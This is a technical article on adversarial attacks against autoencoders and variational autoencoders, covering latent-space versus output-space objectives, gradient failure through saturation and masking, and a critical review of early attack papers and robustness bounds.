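# Latent-space attacks on encoder-decoder models: where the gradient comes from and where it fails

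## Encoders, decoders and the gradients an attacker can use

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. The encoder maps the input, such as an image, to a short list of numbers called the latent vector. The decoder maps the latent vector back to an image, called the reconstruction. Engineers use autoencoders to compress pictures, remove noise and spot anomalies. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion do most of their computation in latent space, the space of all latent vectors, before a decoder turns the result into pixels.

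Autoencoders are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as inputs designed to make a model err even though they resemble valid inputs to a human. Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, where an error is a wrong label. An autoencoder produces no label, so the attacker must first choose what to disrupt: the reconstructed image, the latent vector it is decoded from, or the output of another system that receives the image. This choice determines which gradient the attacker needs, and some gradients fail much more easily than others.

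An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 grey values. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked models whose encoder $E$ reduced these values to a latent vector of 50 numbers and whose decoder $D$ expanded that vector back to 784 values. The reconstruction of an image $x$ is $\hat{x} = D(E(x))$, and for an image of a 7 it should be close to the original. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the image, which still looks like a 7, so that its latent vector lands where the encoder normally puts images of 0, and the decoder draws a 0. This matters when, for example, one person encodes the image and another sees only the decoded version.

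### The variational autoencoder

A plain encoder assigns each input a single point in latent space. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, assigns it a small cloud. For every latent coordinate $j$ the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$, and the decoder receives a random draw from the cloud:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

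where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Writing the draw this way confines the randomness to $\varepsilon$, which depends on neither the input nor the weights. The derivative of $z_j$ with respect to $\mu_j$ is then 1, and with respect to $\sigma_j$ it is $\varepsilon_j$. Kingma and Welling needed those derivatives for training, and an attacker gets them for free. An attacker can also drop the noise and treat $\mu(x)$ as the latent vector, as Kos and colleagues did in their main experiments.

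Training adjusts both networks to minimise a loss with two parts (the negative of a bound that Kingma and Welling maximise):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} \; + \; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)}_{\text{KL divergence from the prior}}$$

The reconstruction part is large when the decoder, given $z$, assigns the original image a low probability. The other part, a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior, here a standard normal. It is zero only when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. The two parts conflict. If the encoder gave every image the same standard normal distribution, the KL part would be zero, but the decoder could not use $z$ to tell a 7 from a 0.

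Neither part of the loss limits how far a small, well-chosen change of $x$ can move $\mu(x)$, which is the quantity an attacker manipulates. The noise $\varepsilon$ only trains the decoder to tolerate small random shifts of the latent vector.

### The attack loop

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also grant the attacker full knowledge of any defence, including the distribution of the random numbers it draws at test time but not their values. This access is often realistic for autoencoders. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, study detectors that flag a picture as synthetic when an image generator's autoencoder reconstructs it with little error. A forger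 who made the picture with an openly released generator already has that autoencoder.

The attack also needs a limit, since replacing the 7 with a 0 would prove nothing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the limit as a set $S$ of allowed perturbations. $S$ usually contains every perturbation whose size under a chosen norm is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets each pixel of an 8-bit image change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest don't change.

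Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, then repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(x^t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase. The attacker runs the model forward to compute $L$, backpropagates to get its derivative with respect to every pixel, and moves each pixel by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $L$. The projection $\Pi$ maps the result to the nearest allowed image, which for an $\ell_\infty$ budget means clipping each pixel. To decrease a quantity, the attacker flips the sign of the step. Demchenko and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget and take 20 steps of $\epsilon/10$ each, enough for a pixel to cross its allowed range from one edge to the other.

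Some attackers replace the hard limit with a penalty on the size of the change. Kos and colleagues minimise $\lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert + L(x')$, where $x'$ is the altered image, $L$ is now a quantity to be made small, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily each unit of visible change is penalised. An attack with a hard limit is naturally judged by how much damage it did, while one with a penalty should also be judged by how large a change it used.

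From their work on image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients with respect to the input will not find significantly better solutions than projected gradient descent does. The conjecture assumes that the gradient carries usable information, so it gives no assurance about a model that lacks such a gradient.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong result, such as a reconstruction that matches a chosen image $x_t$. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong result and pushes the model as far as possible from its normal behaviour. Kos and colleagues point out that in an untargeted attack on an autoencoder, the distance in latent space can always grow, so maximising it with only a penalty on the perturbation's size gives no natural stopping point. A hard limit on that size solves this, because a continuous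 encoder can move its output only so far over a bounded set of images.

### Four objectives and the paths of their gradients

The table lists the common objectives in one notation. $C$ is a classifier that reads latent vectors, $f$ is a separate classifier that reads images, $\ell$ is a classification loss, $y$ is the true label, and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. The table omits the budget or penalty term to keep the objectives readable.

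| Attack | Targeted form | Untargeted form | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the latent vector | $\min_{x'} \ell\big(C(E(x')), y_t\big)$ | $\max_{x'} \ell\big(C(E(x')), y\big)$ | $J_E^\top J_C^\top g$ |
| Output-space attack | $\min_{x'} \lVert D(E(x')) - D(E(x_t)) \rVert^2$ | $\max_{x'} \lVert D(E(x')) - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$ | $J_E^\top J_D^\top v$ |
| Latent-space attack | $\min_{x'} \lVert E(x') - E(x_t) \rVert^2$ | $\max_{x'} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert^2$ | $J_E^\top u$ |
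| Decoder search | $\min_{z} \ell\big(f(D(z)), y_t\big)$ | $\max_{z} \ell\big(f(D(z)), y\big)$ | $J_D^\top J_f^\top g$ |

Each $J$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. The vector on the right of each product is the derivative of the objective with respect to the output where the attacker measures it. This vector is $g$ for the classifier, $v$ (twice the difference between two decoded images) for the decoder, and $u$ (twice the difference between two latent vectors) for the encoder. Backpropagation multiplies it by one transposed Jacobian after another, working back towards the input.

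The forms follow from the chain rule. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder as the product $J_D J_E$, with $J_D$ evaluated at $E(x)$. For the MNIST model, $J_E$ is 50 × 784 and $J_D$ is 784 × 50, so their product is a 784 × 784 matrix of rank at most 50. At least 734 independent directions of pixel change therefore leave the reconstruction unchanged, to a first approximation, and no attack through the encoder can use them locally.

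A latent-space attack leaves out $J_D$, which makes it faster. Of the three attacks that Kos and colleagues set up, only the one on the decoded output has to run the decoder at every step. Leaving out $J_D$ also means that nothing inside the decoder can weaken or destroy the gradient. However, $u$ treats all latent coordinates alike, whereas $J_D^\top v$ weights them by their effect on the image, so a latent-space attack may use much of its budget moving a coordinate that barely affects the image. This matters when the budget runs out halfway, but hardly matters for a targeted attack that reaches its goal, since two identical latent vectors decode to the same image whatever the decoder does.

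A latent-space attack drops the training loss, including its KL term. The output-space attack of Kos and colleagues keeps the full VAE loss and changes only the reconstruction term, which now compares the decoded adversarial image with the decoded target. The KL term therefore still contributes to the gradient. Its contribution reaches the input through the encoder alone and pushes every $\mu_j$ towards 0 and every $\sigma_j$ towards 1, whatever the target. This helps keep the latent vector in the region where the decoder was trained. A pure latent-space attack has no KL term to do this, and Demchenko and colleagues rely on its absence, expecting the largest latent change to move the image away from anything resembling the training data, to where the decoder reconstructs badly. This is plausible, but the objective does not include the decoder's output.

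Their attack on the decoded output also shows that small changes to the objective change the gradient's path. They maximise the perceptual distance between the altered image $x'$ and its reconstruction $D(E(x'))$, because the detectors measure that distance. Since $x'$ appears in both terms, part of the gradient reaches the pixels through the decoder and encoder, and part reaches them directly.

Adding a classifier $C$ on the latent vector lets the attacker use any known attack on classifiers. The attacker freezes the autoencoder and trains $C$ on labelled latent vectors. The attack can fail because $C$ and the decoder $D$ are different functions of the same latent vector, so $C$ may classify a vector as a 0 with high confidence even though $D$ decodes it into an unrecognisable image.

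Decoder search turns the arrangement round. The attacker changes $z$ itself, decodes it, and shows the image to the separate classifier $f$, so the gradient passes through $D$ and never through $E$. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) starts the search from a random vector and keeps $z$ loosely near it. There is no original picture, hence no pixel budget, and people have to judge whether the result shows what it should. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, start instead from the encoding of a real photograph and do want the decoded image to stay close to it. They add a penalty

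$$\lambda_\epsilon \, \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_i \max\big(0,\; |D(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon\big),$$

which is zero while every pixel stays within $\epsilon$ of the original and grows with each violation ($|x|$ is the number of pixel values). They give a reason for not projecting. The decoder is nonlinear, so no simple limit on $z$ corresponds to a limit on pixels, and clipping the decoded image and encoding it again would disturb the latent vector. The reconstruction is never perfect either, so $D(E(x))$ already differs somewhat from $x$ before the search has taken a step.

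### How a gradient fails

Each gradient in the table is a product, so one bad factor makes every gradient that contains it unreliable. An attack can therefore stall even on a model that is not robust at all.

A unit saturates when its output hardly changes with its input. Kingma and Welling describe networks with tanh hidden units and, in the decoder, sigmoid outputs. Both functions flatten out for large positive or negative inputs. A sigmoid with output $s$ has slope $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 0.001 when the output reaches 0.999.

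Rectifier units, which output $\max(0, a)$ for an input $a$, fail differently. Their slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so an inactive unit passes no gradient, and the slope jumps at zero. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) notes that networks of these units have discontinuous gradients. As a result, a direction that helps the attack at one point may be useless a short step away.

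Quantisation replaces a continuous value with the nearest member of a discrete set, as rounding does. The output stays constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) lists defences that discretise a classifier's input to produce this effect. Attackers commonly respond with the straight-through estimator, which treats quantisation as the identity function when computing gradients.

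Near-zero singular values are harder to spot because every derivative exists. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Backpropagation through a layer multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching singular value, so components matched to near-zero values nearly vanish. Ramanaik and colleagues argue that attacks on autoencoders then produce only weak perturbations. Uneven shrinkage is worse than even shrinkage because it changes the direction of the step. Even shrinkage does little harm to an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent.

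Finally, a model may run an inner procedure before it answers, such as a search for the decoder input that best reproduces the image. The procedure may contain a step with no derivative. Athalye and colleagues observe that even when every step has a derivative, a long loop behaves like an extremely deep network, whose gradients tend to vanish or explode. They avoid differentiating through the procedure by searching over the inputs of a function whose outputs the procedure leaves unchanged, which is decoder search when that function is a decoder.

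Gradient masking makes a model appear robust because the attacker's gradient is missing or misleading, even though harmful inputs still exist. It can be designed into a defence or arise by accident. The usual test for it is an adaptive attack, which is built with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient descent missed, or a larger budget brings no more success. Any attack should succeed with an unlimited budget, so one that fails is a poor attack.

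This last check is especially clear-cut for targeted attacks on autoencoders. Once the budget is large enough to include the target image $x_t$, that image is a solution with zero distance in both latent and output space. If an attack stalls above zero at that budget, the optimiser has failed, however robust the model is. Untargeted attacks have no such reference point, because the largest possible change in the output is not known in advance.

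## The first attacks on variational autoencoders, 2016 to 2018

The researchers who first attacked autoencoders disagreed about whether the most direct method works, which is to change the input until the decoded image matches a target. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried it and only blurred the reconstruction, so they attacked the latent vector instead. Kos and colleagues, working at the same time, found an apparently similar attack very successful. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, ran both attacks on the same models. The attack on the output did better on average, but the latent-space attack did better on the simplest models. All these models are tiny by current standards, but the dispute still matters because a blurred reconstruction can mean either that the model resists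 the attack or that the optimiser got stuck.

### One picture sent, another received

Kos and colleagues describe a sender and a receiver who share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent vector, which the receiver decodes. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot alter the transmission, so the attacker adds a faint perturbation to a picture of a kitten and posts it on a web page. When the sender likes the picture and encodes it, the receiver sees a different picture chosen by the attacker, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. Neither has an obvious reason to suspect anything, because the sender sees only the original and the receiver sees only the reconstruction.

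Encoding and decoding can also happen at different times. A surveillance system that compresses video for storage and analyses it later would analyse the decoder's output. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a contract that turns into a different one on its way to the other party.

A decoder can produce only the kinds of images it has learned to produce, and Kos and colleagues assume that the model already reproduces images of the target class well. In the kitten example, a VAE trained only on animals would probably have no latent vector that decodes to a readable payment request. The experiments are therefore more modest, turning one digit or face into another. The attacker needs only one picture of the target, though. Neural image codecs later raised a stricter version of the threat, in which two different pictures compress to exactly the same file.

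### Matching latent vectors

The latent-space attack adapts an older attack on classifiers. According to Kos and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues showed in 2015 that an attacker can alter an image until a classifier's hidden layer responds to it much as it responds to a chosen target image. An autoencoder's latent vector is also a hidden layer, and it is the decoder's only input.

A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution $q(z \mid x)$, so Tabacof and colleagues compare distributions. They look for a perturbation $d$ that solves

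$$\min_{d} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x+d) \,\|\, q(z \mid x_t)\big) + \lambda \lVert d \rVert,$$

while every pixel of $x+d$ stays within its valid range. Both distributions are normal with independent coordinates, which gives the divergence a closed form. With the subscript $a$ for the altered image and $t$ for the target, it is

$$\sum_j \left( \log \frac{\sigma_{t,j}}{\sigma_{a,j}} + \frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2 + (\mu_{a,j} - \mu_{t,j})^2}{2\sigma_{t,j}^2} - \frac{1}{2} \right).$$

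Because the KL divergence divides the squared error in each coordinate of the mean by $\sigma_{t,j}^2$, it gives more weight to coordinates that the encoder specifies precisely for the target. If $\sigma_{t,j} = 0.1$, a mean that is off by 1 adds 50 to the objective. If $\sigma_{t,j} = 1$, as in the prior, the same error adds 0.5. Plain Euclidean distance weights both errors equally, a weakness that the KL divergence partly corrects without running the decoder. Tabacof and colleagues report that the KL divergence worked better than Euclidean distance on variational autoencoders, while Euclidean distance sufficed for ordinary ones.

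Kos and colleagues still used the Euclidean distance between mean vectors, assuming that the latent space is roughly Euclidean. As a target, they also tried the average latent vector of all the 0s in the training set, instead of the latent vector of a single 0. By choosing which pictures to average, an attacker can aim for a property, such as a particular slant or line thickness, without having an example of it. The two kinds of target looked about equally effective.

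Their untargeted version failed. It minimises

$$\lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert - \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert.$$

Kos and colleagues report that this unbounded loss usually produced no reasonable adversarial example. An encoder made of rectifier units shows why. Along any straight path away from the image, each unit eventually stays on or off, and the latent vector then moves at a constant rate per unit of perturbation. If that rate exceeds $\lambda$ in some direction, every further step lowers the loss and the perturbation grows without end. If $\lambda$ exceeds the rate in every direction, lengthening an already long perturbation raises the loss. Raising $\lambda$ therefore doesn't gradually shorten the perturbation the way it does in a targeted attack. Clipping pixels to their valid range would stop the growth, but typically long after the picture had become unrecognisable.

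The failure is not evidence for or against the model's robustness. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, 2021) returned to the untargeted version. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) write it as maximising a symmetric KL divergence between the two latent distributions inside a fixed radius.

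### The price of a convincing reconstruction

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but a reconstruction can resemble the target a little or a lot, so Tabacof and colleagues measured the whole range of resemblance. They drew 25 random pairs of an original and a target image and attacked each pair with 100 values of $\lambda$ between $2^{-20}$ and $2^{20}$. Their VAEs had 20 latent coordinates for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

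Each attack is a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the size of the perturbation, where 0 is no change and 1 is the distance between the original and the target. The vertical axis shows the distance from the reconstruction to the target, scaled so that 0 is the distance when the model reconstructs the target itself and 1 is the distance when it reconstructs the unaltered original.

On these graphs, the distance to the target falls almost in a straight line as the perturbation grows, until the latent vector essentially equals the target's and the line goes flat. Tabacof and colleagues call this point the hinge. They had hoped for a sudden drop, where a small extra change would transform the reconstruction, but perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstruction almost unchanged. By tuning $\lambda$ by hand, they could still find compromises in which the altered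 image resembled the original and the reconstruction approached the target. They concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers.

Their own comparison weakens that conclusion somewhat. A classifier's probabilities changed suddenly as the perturbation grew, but its logits, the numbers that the last layer converts into probabilities, changed linearly. With two classes, moving the logit from 2 to −2 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, while moving it another 4, to −6, lowers it by only another 0.12. So a classifier's internal response is about as gradual as an autoencoder's. A classifier is easier to fool largely because the attacker only has to cross a boundary, whereas a targeted attack on an autoencoder has to reach the target.

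Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues summarized the graph by the area under its curve. They used 20 image pairs and 51 values of $\lambda$, including zero, and averaged 128 attempts for each point because a VAE's output is random. A large area means the reconstruction stayed far from the target, which they interpreted as resistance to the attack.

A rough reference value for this area is 0.5, the result of ignoring gradients and simply blending the two pictures. With weight $w$ on the target, the perturbation has size $w$. If the autoencoder reproduces blends faithfully, which is only approximately true, the distance to the target is $1-w$, so the curve is a diagonal. An attack that beats blending has a smaller area. If its curve is a straight line that reaches the target at a hinge $h$, the area is $h/2$.

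The latent-space attack on the simplest VAE gave an average area of 0.25, which corresponds to a hinge at about 0.5. By this estimate, the attacker has to change the input about half as much as replacing it with the target would. People notice a change of that size, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found no attack that reconstructed the target well without immediately visible distortion of the input.

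The perturbations of Kos and colleagues were also large. Their latent-space attack changed pixels by a root mean square of 0.105 on MNIST and 0.051 on SVHN. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both figures are well above the limit of 8/255, or 0.031, which is common in work on classifiers. Of twelve altered house numbers they print, two look like zeros themselves, and two more look like either digit depending on whether the viewer attends to the light or the dark areas. The size of the change alone does not explain the attack's success, since random noise of the same magnitude left the reconstructions nearly unchanged. Much of the disagreement over how vulnerable these models were thus comes from the use of different criteria. Kos and colleagues counted how often the reconstruction changed into the target digit, while Tabacof and colleagues measured how large a change that took.

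### Why fooling a classifier was not enough

Kos and colleagues compared three attacks, mostly on a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE trained together with a discriminator, a network that classifies images as real or generated. Its reconstructions are sharper than a plain VAE's. They used 1,024 latent coordinates for SVHN and 2,048 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that they scaled to 64 × 64 pixels, compared with 50 for MNIST.

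The classifier $C$ that they trained on the latent vectors reached 98.05% accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits, and their attack fooled it almost every time. With 4 as the target, $C$ classified every altered image as a 4, but 0% of the reconstructions came out as a 4, whatever the source digit. Most of them looked like a 5. With 0 as the target, between 29% and 90% of the reconstructions came out as a 0, depending on the source digit.

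This happens because $C$ was trained on the latent vectors of real digits, which occupy a small part of a 50-dimensional space. It learned to separate 4s from 5s in that part, but its training did not constrain its answers elsewhere. Its decision boundaries extend into the empty regions, where a vector can lie far on the "4" side without being near the encoding of any real 4. The gradient of the classification loss leads the attacker towards such vectors as readily as towards encodings of real 4s, because the loss depends only on the classifier's confidence. The decoder then receives a vector unlike any it was trained on, and its output need not match the classifier's label. A latent-space attack avoids this problem because it aims at a vector whose decoding the attacker can inspect in advance.

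A classifier that the perturbation fools cannot be used to measure the failure, so Kos and colleagues decoded the latent vector, encoded the resulting picture again, and classified the new latent vector, computing $C(E(D(E(x'))))$. The decoded picture has lost most of the perturbation, so $C$ receives something closer to an ordinary input. This loop improved the classifier's accuracy under attack by 60% on average. The method still counts any recognisable 4 as a success, whether or not it looks like the target image, and it needs labelled classes, as Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues point out.

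### Latent distance against output error

One of Kos and colleagues' other two attacks minimised the latent distance to the target. The other minimised the VAE loss, with the decoded target in place of the input. The table gives the average perturbation size ($\ell_2$ norm) and the seconds needed to generate 1,000 adversarial images.

| Attack by Kos and colleagues | MNIST size | MNIST time | SVHN size | SVHN time |
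|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent distance | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

They conclude that the latent attack "consistently gives the best results in our experiments". This is true of speed, since the latent attack takes about a third as long as the VAE-loss attack, but their other results are more mixed.

On MNIST, the latent attack used the smallest perturbations and succeeded about as often as the VAE-loss attack. With class averages as targets, both attacks turned at least 96% of the other digits into zeros. Both were less reliable with 9 as the target. Depending on the source digit, the latent attack succeeded in 28% to 97% of cases and the VAE-loss attack in 16% to 90%. Another comparison in the paper is unusable because the two attacks' success rates agree to the last decimal for all 90 source-target digit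 pairs. A copying error seems more likely than a real match, since two different losses, each optimised for 1,000 steps, would hardly give identical results. Kos and colleagues consider the agreement expected because the target images were the same.

On SVHN, the latent attack was the most successful of the three. With a single picture of a 0 as the target, it produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 reconstructions, compared with about 5 for the VAE-loss attack. The VAE-loss attack's success rate never exceeded 13% for any combination of source and target digit. The latent attack's success rate varied with the target, from 90% to 99% for a 5 but only 5% to 14% for an 8. It also used the largest perturbations. The classifier attack used small perturbations, but Kos and colleagues found no value of $\lambda$ that made it effective on SVHN.

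The VAE-loss attack's perturbations were 84% as long as the latent attack's but had almost no effect. This looks more like a failure of optimisation than like robustness, because the latent attack had found inputs that made the same model draw zeros. Both attacks used $\lambda = 10$, so those inputs would have raised the VAE-loss attack's penalty by an average of only $10 \times (2.80 - 2.36) = 4.4$. If they lowered the rest of its loss by more than that, the optimiser had missed better solutions. Evaluating the VAE loss on the latent attack's images would show whether it had.

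The CelebA results directly contradict the summary. Kos and colleagues got "even better results" there from the VAE-loss attack, with an average perturbation of 8.98 against 9.78 for the latent attack. They judged the faces by eye and used a different $\lambda$ for each attack, so the margin may mean little, but it doesn't favor the latent attack. Later authors still repeated the summary. Wiyatno and colleagues say in their review that the latent attack was the most effective, and *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) calls it the best-performing attack in the literature, citing all three early papers.

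One of those papers, by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, has results that suggest the opposite. They attacked two VAEs, one fully connected and one convolutional, and several versions of DRAW, a recurrent VAE that generates the image in steps and can use attention to work on one part at a time. The table shows the area under the curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. Lower values mean a more successful attack.

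| Model attacked by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues | Latent-space attack | Output-space attack |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |
| All models | 46 | 33 |

The latent-space attack did slightly better on every single-step model and much worse on both 16-step models. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that DRAW's recurrence and its attention each make it more resistant. The conclusion about recurrence depends heavily on the latent-space attack. An attacker who picks the better attack for each model gets 26 on the 16-step DRAW without attention, nearly the same as the 25 on the plain VAE. Only DRAW with attention remains clearly harder to attack, at 47.

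The values of 75 and 95 are also well above the 50 that blending the two pictures would give. They reflect a failed attack, since the optimiser did not find the target image or anything near it, even though the setting $\lambda = 0$ allowed the target itself as a solution.

It is less clear why the latent-space attack failed on DRAW. If the gradient had vanished inside the encoder, the output-space attack should have failed too, because both gradients reach the pixels through the encoder. The cause may be DRAW's feedback. Tabacof and colleagues note that DRAW feeds the reconstruction error back as it draws, so what it encodes at one step depends on what it has already drawn. Even a latent-space attack on DRAW therefore has to differentiate through the decoder, and it must match 16 linked distributions instead of one.

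### Saturation in a one-dimensional example

Saturation is an obvious possible cause when an output-space attack stalls. A constructed example in which the input, latent vector and output are each a single number shows how strong the effect can be. The encoder is $z = 2x$ and the decoder is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(10z)$. The attacker starts from $x = 0.5$, so $z = 1$ and the output is 0.99995. The target latent value is −1, which decodes to 0.00005.

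The slope of the decoder at $z = 1$ is $10 \times 0.99995 \times 0.00005$, or about 0.00045. For the squared output error, the chain rule multiplies twice the error (about 2) by this slope and by the encoder's slope of 2, so the gradient with respect to $x$ has a size of only 0.0018, even though the error is nearly as large as it can be. The squared latent distance $(z+1)^2$ does not involve the decoder, and its gradient is $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$.

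The attacker can also keep the output as the objective but replace squared error with cross-entropy. With output $s$ and target $t$, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to $s$ is $(s-t)/(s(1-s))$. The denominator cancels the factor $s(1-s)$ in the sigmoid's slope, which leaves $(s-t) \times 10 \times 2$, or about 20. This gradient is larger than the latent one, even though it passes through the same saturated decoder.

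If the encoder is replaced by $\tanh(10x)$, its output at $x = 0.5$ is still almost exactly 1, but its slope there drops from 2 to 0.0018. All three gradients contain this slope as a factor.

| Objective (constructed example) | Encoder $2x$ | Encoder $\tanh(10x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared output error | 0.0018 | 0.0000017 |
| Squared latent distance | 8 | 0.007 |
| Cross-entropy on the output | 20 | 0.018 |

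A latent-space attack avoids saturation in the decoder but not in the encoder. An attack on the output can avoid saturation at the decoder's last unit by using a better loss.

Projected gradient descent would still succeed here, because the gradient's sign is right, but an attack with a penalty on the perturbation can fail. For example, if the encoder is again $2x$ and the attacker minimises $|x' - 0.5|$ plus the squared output error, so that $\lambda = 1$, the sum is about 1 at the starting point. At $x' = -0.08$ it is about 0.61 and the output has fallen from nearly 1 to 0.17, so a better input exists. But at the start the penalty's slope is 1 and the opposing slope of the output error is only 0.0018, so an optimiser that follows the gradient does not move. If the attacker uses squared latent distance instead, the opposing slope is 8 and the attack reaches $x' = -0.375$, which decodes to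 0.0006. An evaluator who had tried only squared output error would therefore have wrongly called this model robust.

None of the three teams shows that saturation caused its output attacks to fail. Tabacof and colleagues mention their failed attempt in one sentence, without describing the set-up or suggesting a cause. The blur they saw could also arise because an optimiser that cannot reach the target can still reduce a pixel-by-pixel distance by producing a grey average of the two pictures. Kos and colleagues describe the reconstruction term of the VAE loss as a cross-entropy. If they used that form on SVHN, a saturated output sigmoid can't explain why only 5 of 100 reconstructions became zeros, though saturation deeper in the network could.

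The results of Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues fit the suspicion best. They measured output error by $\ell_2$ distance on all three datasets, but modelled pixels as on-or-off variables only for MNIST, which usually means that the decoder ends in a sigmoid. On MNIST, the latent-space attack beat the output-space attack on all four single-step models, by 27 to 35 on the plain VAE and by 35 to 56 on the convolutional one. For SVHN and CelebA, they modelled pixels as normally distributed. On those two VAEs, the attacks were within a point of each other on SVHN, and the output-space attack was ahead on CelebA. However, the datasets differ in many other ways. The output-space attack also worked well on MNIST against the 16-step DRAW without attention. Repeating the MNIST attacks with cross-entropy would isolate the effect of the output sigmoid.

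## Variational autoencoders built or repaired to resist attack

The noise in a VAE trains its decoder to tolerate latent shifts of about the same size, so an attacker has to move the latent vector further than that. The pixel change this requires depends on the encoder's Jacobian, because a more sensitive encoder turns a small pixel change into a large latent shift. Most defences therefore add noise or make the network less sensitive. Both changes can also give the attacker a poorer gradient, which makes it hard to establish that a defended model has fewer harmful inputs.

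### The robustness margin

A classifier has a natural margin, the distance within which no perturbation changes the label. A VAE has none, because its reconstruction shifts a little with every change of the input and varies from draw to draw even without one. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore set a tolerance $r$. They call a VAE $r$-robust to a perturbation if its reconstruction is more likely than not to land within Euclidean distance $r$ of $D(\mu(x))$, the noise-free reconstruction of the original. The margin $R(x)$ is the largest radius within which this holds for every perturbation. To first order, they show that

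$$R(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\min_j \sigma_j(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p_0)}{\lVert J_\mu(x) \rVert_F}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the reconstruction lies within $r$ without an attack, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. $J_\mu$ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and its Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

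The proof uses the worst possible decoder, in which a flat boundary in latent space separates acceptable reconstructions from unacceptable ones. If $p_0 = 0.9$, the mean lies 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, and the attacker has to push it that far before half of the draws cross. The boundary is closest when it is perpendicular to the coordinate with the least noise, which is why the formula contains the smallest $\sigma_j$. Dividing by the Jacobian's norm converts this latent distance into a pixel distance. With a smallest $\sigma_j$ of 0.1 and a Jacobian norm of 0.5, the margin is at least $0.1 \times 1.28 / 0.5$, or about 0.26.

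The bound treats the encoder as linear near $x$, which is exact for an encoder made of rectifier units as long as no unit switches on or off within the margin. It also assumes that the attack changes the mean but not the noise. Camuto and colleagues support this assumption with experiments in which attacks on the mean caused most of the damage.

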